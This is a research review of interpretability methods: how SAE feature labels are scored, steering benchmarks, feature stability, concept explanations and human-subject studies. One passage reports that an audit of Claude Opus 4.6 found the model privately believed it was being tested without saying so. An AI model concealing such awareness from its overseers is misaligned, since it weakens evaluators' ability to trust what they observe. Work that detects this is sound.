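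A more basic problem is that the test items may give away the answers. In fuzzing, the scorer sees a label and a text with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) trained a small scorer on such items for features of GPT-2 small. Without any label, the scorer reached 83% of its score with one. The paper also cites findings that SAEs with random feature directions and SAEs trained on random networks score nearly as well as normal ones. High scores on this kind of test are therefore weak evidence that a label is right. The scores may still rank labels correctly, and the paper does not show that published rankings are wrong.

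Smith and colleagues note that averaging scores equally across features can also mislead, because a few hard-to-interpret features lower an SAE's average only slightly even if they fire all the time. They suggest weighting each feature's score by how often it fires.

Newer tests of feature labels include harder cases. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models write one-sentence labels and test each other's labels. Besides random texts on which the feature is inactive, the test includes texts that activate a different feature with a similar direction. A label like "plural nouns" would do badly if features with similar directions also activated on plural nouns.

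To test a feature's label, *From Input to Output* (2026) has a language model write prompts that should activate the feature and others that are close in meaning but should not. It combines the two success rates with a harmonic mean, which a low rate pulls down more than it would a plain average. A label that is right for 90% of the prompts that should activate the feature and 30% of the others scores 0.45, compared with a plain average of 0.6. A separate score measures whether the label describes the feature's effect on the output.

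### Simple baselines on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE features matched their labels. Wu and colleagues took 500 labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, for each of four layers in two Gemma models. For each label, a language model wrote passages that contained the concept and passages that did not, including some that used a related word in another sense.

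The detection task was to tell the passages apart. The steering task was to change the model's activations so that its answers incorporated the concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it incorporated the concept, how fluent it was and how well it followed the instruction. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

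| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activations without the concept from those with it. LoRA is a cheap form of extra training.

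The AUROC of 0.695 directly measures how well a label predicts when its feature fires. The labels did better than chance but much worse than a simple count of words. When Wu and colleagues instead used labelled passages to find the feature that best matched each concept, the AUROC rose to 0.917, so suitable features often existed under another label. Wu and colleagues partly blame the low score on the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss broader ideas.

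Detection improved, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. This fits Doumanoglou and colleagues' argument that detecting a concept and changing it require different directions.

### Steering with better labels

Some features have the effect their labels suggest. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that activates on certain apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as one would expect from words like "let's".

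In a reply to AxBench, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that poor labels had put SAEs at a disadvantage. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They counted a feature as predicting a post's tag if it was active on a large enough share of the post's tokens, and matched features to the tags those features predicted best. They then kept features that a separate score marked as likely to affect the output, and selected the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

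To steer, they set feature $f$ to a chosen value $\alpha$ and add the SAE's reconstruction error back. The decoder is linear, so this reduces to

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f ,$$

where $z_f$ is the feature's original activation and $d_f$ its direction. Everything the SAE failed to rebuild stays in $x$. An SAE with a large reconstruction error can therefore still steer well.

The selected features scored close to LoRA's reference score on AxBench but below prompting. This shows that SAEs contain some features with accurate labels and predictable effects, but not that typical features are like this, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the best matches, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled from a catalogue. The method also needs a labelled dataset, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

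A feature can be easy to interpret without being useful for steering a model's output. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) selected features by how much they changed the model's confidence about the next token. This improved steering by 52.52% over the best earlier criterion of its kind. Among the selected features, however, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance was about zero or even negative.

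In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that partly suppressing SAE features to weaken a concept gave more precise control than doing the same to the base model's units.

### Features that change with the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights, and two runs on the same activations can learn different features. Researchers usually compare runs by the cosine similarity of their feature directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, counts a feature as paired if another run has one with a similarity above 0.7. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are rarely that similar, but the directions of paired features can still differ by up to about 45 degrees.

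*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on up to a billion tokens. About 64% of the features were stable across seeds when 64 could be active at once, about 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. Six statistics from a single run predicted which features were stable with an AUROC of 0.869, so an analyst could flag features likely to be unstable without training a second SAE.

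The unstable features seem to matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. The unstable features are still not just noise, because different runs can find the same small group of dimensions but divide it along different axes, like the rotated size and height factors in the impossibility result for disentanglement. In such cases, an analyst can trust the group more than any one feature's label.

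*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) disputes the view that SAE features are unstable. It predicts that larger SAEs recover the features of smaller SAEs and add rarer features, and that SAEs trained on different datasets share the features common in both datasets. These predictions held for SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. The result is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' findings if common features are stable and rare ones are not. The paper did not test models that generate text, so the result has less bearing on them.

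As with SHAPCA's maps, consistency across runs does not show that the features are the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may have a different structure, but nobody knows a language model's true features, so the same check can't be run there.

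### Known and unknown concepts

After their results on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, though they did not call them useless. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached a similar conclusion about SAE probes, which beat the baselines on some datasets but did not consistently improve results when added to a set of other methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from the same team as that paper, reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team found a strong baseline.

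Peng, Movva and colleagues reply in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that these tests all involve concepts researchers had already chosen. Someone with labelled examples of harmful requests can train a probe and does not need an SAE. But a probe cannot reveal a pattern that nobody has thought to label, and Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are good for finding such patterns.

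In Smith and colleagues' work, for example, SAE probes showed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and that a probe could rely on this difference. They corrected the data before making the comparison, and the correction also helped the ordinary probes. However, they think they could have found the problem without SAEs, given more time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also reports similar results from simpler methods on tasks of this kind.

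The results up to late 2026 support using SAEs to form hypotheses about what a model is responding to, provided that someone then tests them on the model itself. Detecting or controlling a known concept is usually easier by other means. Anthropic's researchers still use SAEs, and their *Circuits Updates* (2026), an informal report from June, calls them a valuable tool and describes early work on a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

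### Text descriptions and single neurons

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) compress activations into ordinary text instead of using a dictionary of sparse features. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. They train the two models together to reduce the reconstruction error.

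This method joins the two questions about SAEs, because the description is both the label and the only information the second model has for rebuilding the activation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with other methods. Such checks are necessary because training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, so a description could help the second model rebuild the activation and still mislead a person.

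Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, question whether the activations need rewriting. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an early image network, were due to flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it, rather than superposition. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the wider claim about neural networks as a working hypothesis.

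Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, make a similar case for language models. They report that MLP neurons are sparse, behave predictably and can be described briefly. An explanation that used all the original neurons would have no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues had found the opposite ranking, with transcoder features scoring clearly better than neurons on every measure they used, including automated interpretability scores. Their 2025 study kept only neurons with activations above a threshold and did not have Goodfire's newer descriptions. A fairer comparison would test both kinds of unit on the same model with the same harder labelling tests.

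## Experiments on what people understand

Many of the readability scores for language-model features come from other language models. Experiments with people can test, among other things, whether they recognise a feature, can predict what the model will do, and make better decisions when given an explanation. An explanation that succeeds on one of these measures may fail on the others.

### Recognising concepts

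*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) explains image classifiers through concepts named in advance. GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model locates them in photographs. ConEx drops attributes that rarely appear or cover too little of the object. The direction for a concept is the difference in means between image segments that show it and segments that show other concepts. ConEx then combines a map of where each concept appears with an LRP heatmap.

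The main user study compared ConEx with ACE and with MCD, a method whose concepts can span several dimensions. Its 58 participants did the matching task from Zhang and colleagues' ICE experiment, picking up to three of the five candidates or none. They also judged whether each concept was recognisable and briefly described those that were. Elisha and colleagues used word embeddings to measure how similar the descriptions were. Ideally, descriptions of the same concept resemble each other but not those of other concepts.

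The table shows these results alongside two faithfulness scores for the same network, ResNet50. Higher scores are better for concept insertion, and lower scores are better for concept deletion.

| Method | Correct matches | Judged recognisable | Similarity, same concept | Similarity, different concepts | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 | 51.2 | 8.7 |
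| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 44.9 | 10.8 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 | 48.2 | 9.6 |

ConEx was significantly better than both rivals on all four human measures. Elisha and colleagues take this as evidence that faithful explanations are easier to understand. But the results for the other two methods suggest the opposite. MCD was more faithful than ACE on both scores, yet people matched its concepts far less often (p = 0.028). PCA had the same strength and weakness in the ICE experiment.

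ConEx also narrowly beat eight pixel-based methods on the ordinary insertion and deletion tests. On ImageNet with ResNet50, it scored 59.1 on insertion and 8.5 on deletion, against 58.0 and 9.5 for the best of them. But the deletion test favours ConEx, because ConEx weights each concept by how far the class probability falls when its region is blanked out.

Another test used artificial birds and removed one body part at a time. Its correctness score is

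$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\bar\rho ,$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average rank correlation between the importance of each part and the fall in the class score without it. ConEx had the highest score of six methods, 0.64, but this corresponds to a correlation of only 0.28.

A bigger worry is that the concepts come from GPT-4o, which proposes what a hornbill or a carton should look like, and the filter favours attributes that cover the object. If a network relies on the background or a watermark, ConEx may still produce an explanation made up of recognisable parts of the object. Participants rated how well the concept sets for ten classes fitted those classes, giving an average of 8.5 out of 10, but a concept can fit a class without being what the network uses.

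### Predicting a model from a partly wrong explanation

Forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output, is a more demanding test than matching. If they can't rely on prior knowledge, they need some grasp of the model's rule to predict better than chance.

Baer and colleagues used forward simulation to test whether more faithful explanations help people understand more. Unlike earlier studies, theirs varied only the correctness of the explanations and kept their appearance the same.

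The researchers simulated the AI so that they would know its rule exactly. Each input was a random, wandering curve of 200 points with an added peak (class A) or valley (class B) 30 points long. The curves had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to spot without help. A heatmap highlighted part of the curve. In the fully correct version, the highlight covered the added feature. In the others, it was shifted sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it lay on the feature.

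Because the highlight's position did not reveal the class, participants had to look at the curve underneath and learn that a peak meant A and a valley meant B. Each of the 200 participants saw one level of correctness. They practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more, still with heatmaps but without feedback.

| Correctness | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
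|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, and also fell significantly between 85% and 70%. The fall of 6.6 percentage points between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. Between 70% and 55%, Baer and colleagues found no significant fall and could rule out one of 10 points or more.

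They suggest a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% correctness, below which further errors make little difference. However, accuracy at 70% correctness was already so close to guessing that it could not fall much further. An easier task might have shown a steadier decline.

The averages don't show how sharply participants were split. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors in the explanation therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone's predictions slightly worse.

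Participants who predicted well could not always state the rule. Of the 23 who succeeded, 12 named the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two reported none. Some may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words.

Participants also rated five statements adapted from a satisfaction scale, but the study did not measure trust. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% correctness, 40% and 37% respectively still agreed, although their groups predicted at close to chance. Ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the explanations were fully correct, but most of the correlations were near zero at the other levels.

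### From heatmaps to combined features

These percentages do not transfer directly to combined features. In this experiment, an explanation with 70% correctness highlights partly the wrong place. That is a different fault from keeping only 70% of the variance, or from changing 30% of the predictions by rebuilding the input. Baer and colleagues say that concept-based explanations would need their own version of the experiment.

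Combined features can also mislead in ways that a shifted heatmap cannot, because a heatmap's reader can look at the curve beneath a misplaced highlight. Someone who sees only a bar labelled "writing style" cannot tell that the factor also changes the digit.

However, a combined feature can directly express a rule that readers would have to work out from a heatmap. In this task, a feature such as "height of the added bump", positive for peaks and negative for valleys, would have made the rule almost obvious. Baer and colleagues tested only heatmaps, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

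Their finding about self-ratings carries over better, because confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in the ICE experiment.

### Predicting image and text classifiers from concepts

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 465 participants on the same kind of prediction task that CRAFT's developers had used. They compared ACE and CRAFT with their own method, VisionLogic. It finds a small set of last-layer activations that is enough to reproduce the model's prediction, then looks for image regions that switch each activation off when blurred. A control group saw bottom-up saliency maps. As in CRAFT's study, a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

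| Task | Saliency control | ACE | CRAFT | VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| Otter or beaver | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

CRAFT scored 1.53 on huskies and wolves in its developers' study but 0.89 in Geng and colleagues' study, so people in the later study did slightly worse with it than without any explanation. Geng and colleagues used adapted datasets and reran all the methods, which may account for some of the difference. The benefit of CRAFT's concepts evidently depends on details of the experiment.

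VisionLogic did significantly better than every other condition on huskies and wolves. On otters and beavers, Geng and colleagues report a significant advantage over ACE and CRAFT, but not over the condition without explanations, where people already reached 92.2% accuracy by the last session. VisionLogic's features are single activations rather than combined directions. Its success may come from this choice or from the blurring step, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

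Sixt and colleagues had earlier tried another way to display a combined feature. Besides the picture grid and the highlighted concepts, their study of abstract animals included a group that saw counterfactual images, which show how an input would have to change to alter the prediction. The classifier was an invertible network with features $z = \varphi(x)$ and a linear last step, $w^\top z + b$. To make the images, Sixt and colleagues moved $z$ along $w$ and converted it back into a picture:

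$$\tilde x = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w) .$$

As $\alpha$ changes, viewers see the animal's legs, colour and blocks change with the network's output. This avoids the overlap problem of highlighted regions.

Participants who saw these images judged 84.5% of the attributes correctly, compared with 80.8% for the picture grid, but the difference was not significant. They recognised more often that the network used colour (82.3% against 59.2%) and less often that the background was irrelevant (79.0% against 95.8%). The background had changed very slightly along with everything else, and 12 people took this as evidence that the background mattered. Poor reconstruction was not the cause, because the network can be inverted exactly.

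For text classifiers, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reports that people predicted the model's output more accurately with concept explanations than without them. Their accuracy with the paper's method, ECO-Concept, was 98.3% on beer reviews and 86.7% on news articles, compared with 83.3% and 78.3% with an earlier concept method. But participants saw the explanation while making each prediction. If an explanation for a news article highlights sports vocabulary, a reader can guess "sports" without learning anything general about the model. Baer and colleagues prevented this by making the highlight's position independent of the class.

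Some researchers use language models in place of human participants to save money and time. *ConSim* (2025) does this to compare concept explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) extends that work and finds that the language models can bypass the explanations. A language model may predict a classifier's output by solving the task itself, in which case the correct prediction is little evidence that the explanation helped.

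Direct comparisons between original and combined features are rare. CRAFT's 2022 study compared concepts with pixel heatmaps, but VisionLogic used saliency maps only as a control, and Baer and colleagues tested no combined features. None of these recent experiments compared a group given pixel, word or column attributions with a group given combined features for the same model.

### Making better decisions

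There is even less evidence on decisions. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues studied concept bottleneck models in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025). These models predict named concepts from an image, then use them to predict the answer. In one experiment, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from a model. Its concepts described the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand.

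Half of the groups had a model that was about 99% accurate on its test data, and the others had one that was about 81% accurate. People with the better model chose the correct move 84.6% of the time without explanations and 91.0% with concepts. With the weaker model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. Across both models, the improvement was just significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.042). The groups had only about 13 people each, and Furby and colleagues ran many comparisons.

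Some groups could also move sliders to change the concepts and see how the model's advice changed. The sliders did not significantly improve accuracy any further. With the better model, people with sliders were right between 83.4% and 86.6% of the time, less often than people who saw only the concepts.

In the second experiment, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model. They were right 78.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the model on the same images. All of them saw the concepts, so the experiment can't show whether the concepts helped. Those who never adjusted a concept agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, which Furby and colleagues interpret as a sign of too much trust.

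Doctors who also saw saliency maps were right more often (81.7% against 75.0%), but the difference could be due to chance. Nobody in either experiment saw saliency maps without concepts, so the results don't show which kind of explanation leads to better decisions.

Understanding a model correctly may not change people's decisions about it. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people judged a model fit for use even though they knew it was biased.

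### Which features suit which reader

Zytek and colleagues drew on projects in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, healthcare and satellite monitoring, and concluded that models are only as interpretable as their features. Much of their evidence comes from practical experience rather than controlled comparisons. They reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features and found only one that directly measured with users how interpretable features were.

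Zytek and colleagues propose ten properties that a feature can have. The table shows how seven of them apply to Brenning's first texture component, to reflectance at 1,200 nanometres in a classifier trained on wavelengths, and to the attribute "smiling" in Latent SHAP. The list was developed for tabular data, so applying it to a face attribute goes slightly beyond its intended use.

| Property | Meaning | Texture component | Reflectance at 1,200 nm | "Smiling" |
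|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | In words or codes the reader knows | Only with a name or its loadings | Yes, for a specialist | Yes |
| Human-worded | In the reader's natural wording | Partly, as "overall stripedness" | Yes, for a specialist | Yes |
| Understandable | A real quantity the reader can reason about | Partly | Yes, for a specialist | Yes |
| Meaningful | The reader expects it to relate to the outcome | Yes, since rock glaciers have ridges | Yes, since fat absorbs light there | Depends on the outcome |
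| Trackable | Traceable to the raw data | Yes | Yes | Only through a second network |
| Simulatable | The reader could recompute it | Only with the filters, loadings and a computer | Yes | No |
| Model-ready | In the form the model uses | No | Yes | No |

The remaining properties are that a feature is predictive of the outcome, is in a format the model accepts, and is an abstract concept that experts have built from the data, such as a student's "participation".

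Developers mostly need model-ready and predictive features, because they want to know what the model computes. A surgeon or social worker making a decision usually needs readable, understandable and meaningful features. Security analysts also need trackable features, because they have to investigate the web domains behind an alert. People affected by a decision often have neither technical nor specialist knowledge, so plain wording matters most for them.

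A combined feature can suit these readers if its formula is simple. Zytek and colleagues suggest adding up a child's referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into one total. A screener can recompute that sum, whereas a principal component of the same records might combine hundreds of columns, with small positive and negative weights. They also recommend undoing changes made only for the model, for example by turning "gender is male: TRUE" back into "gender: male".

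None of the properties on the list covers whether a feature's name is accurate. Renaming FactorECG's factor 25 "QRS duration" would make it readable and human-worded, but the name would be inaccurate.

Explaining a model only through features that readers find meaningful can also hide how it works. In the child-welfare project, an explanation listed missing birth dates for both parents as a reason for a lower risk score. A specialist could not imagine why that would protect a child. Leaving the feature out of the explanation would have avoided the confusion but hidden a questionable part of the model.
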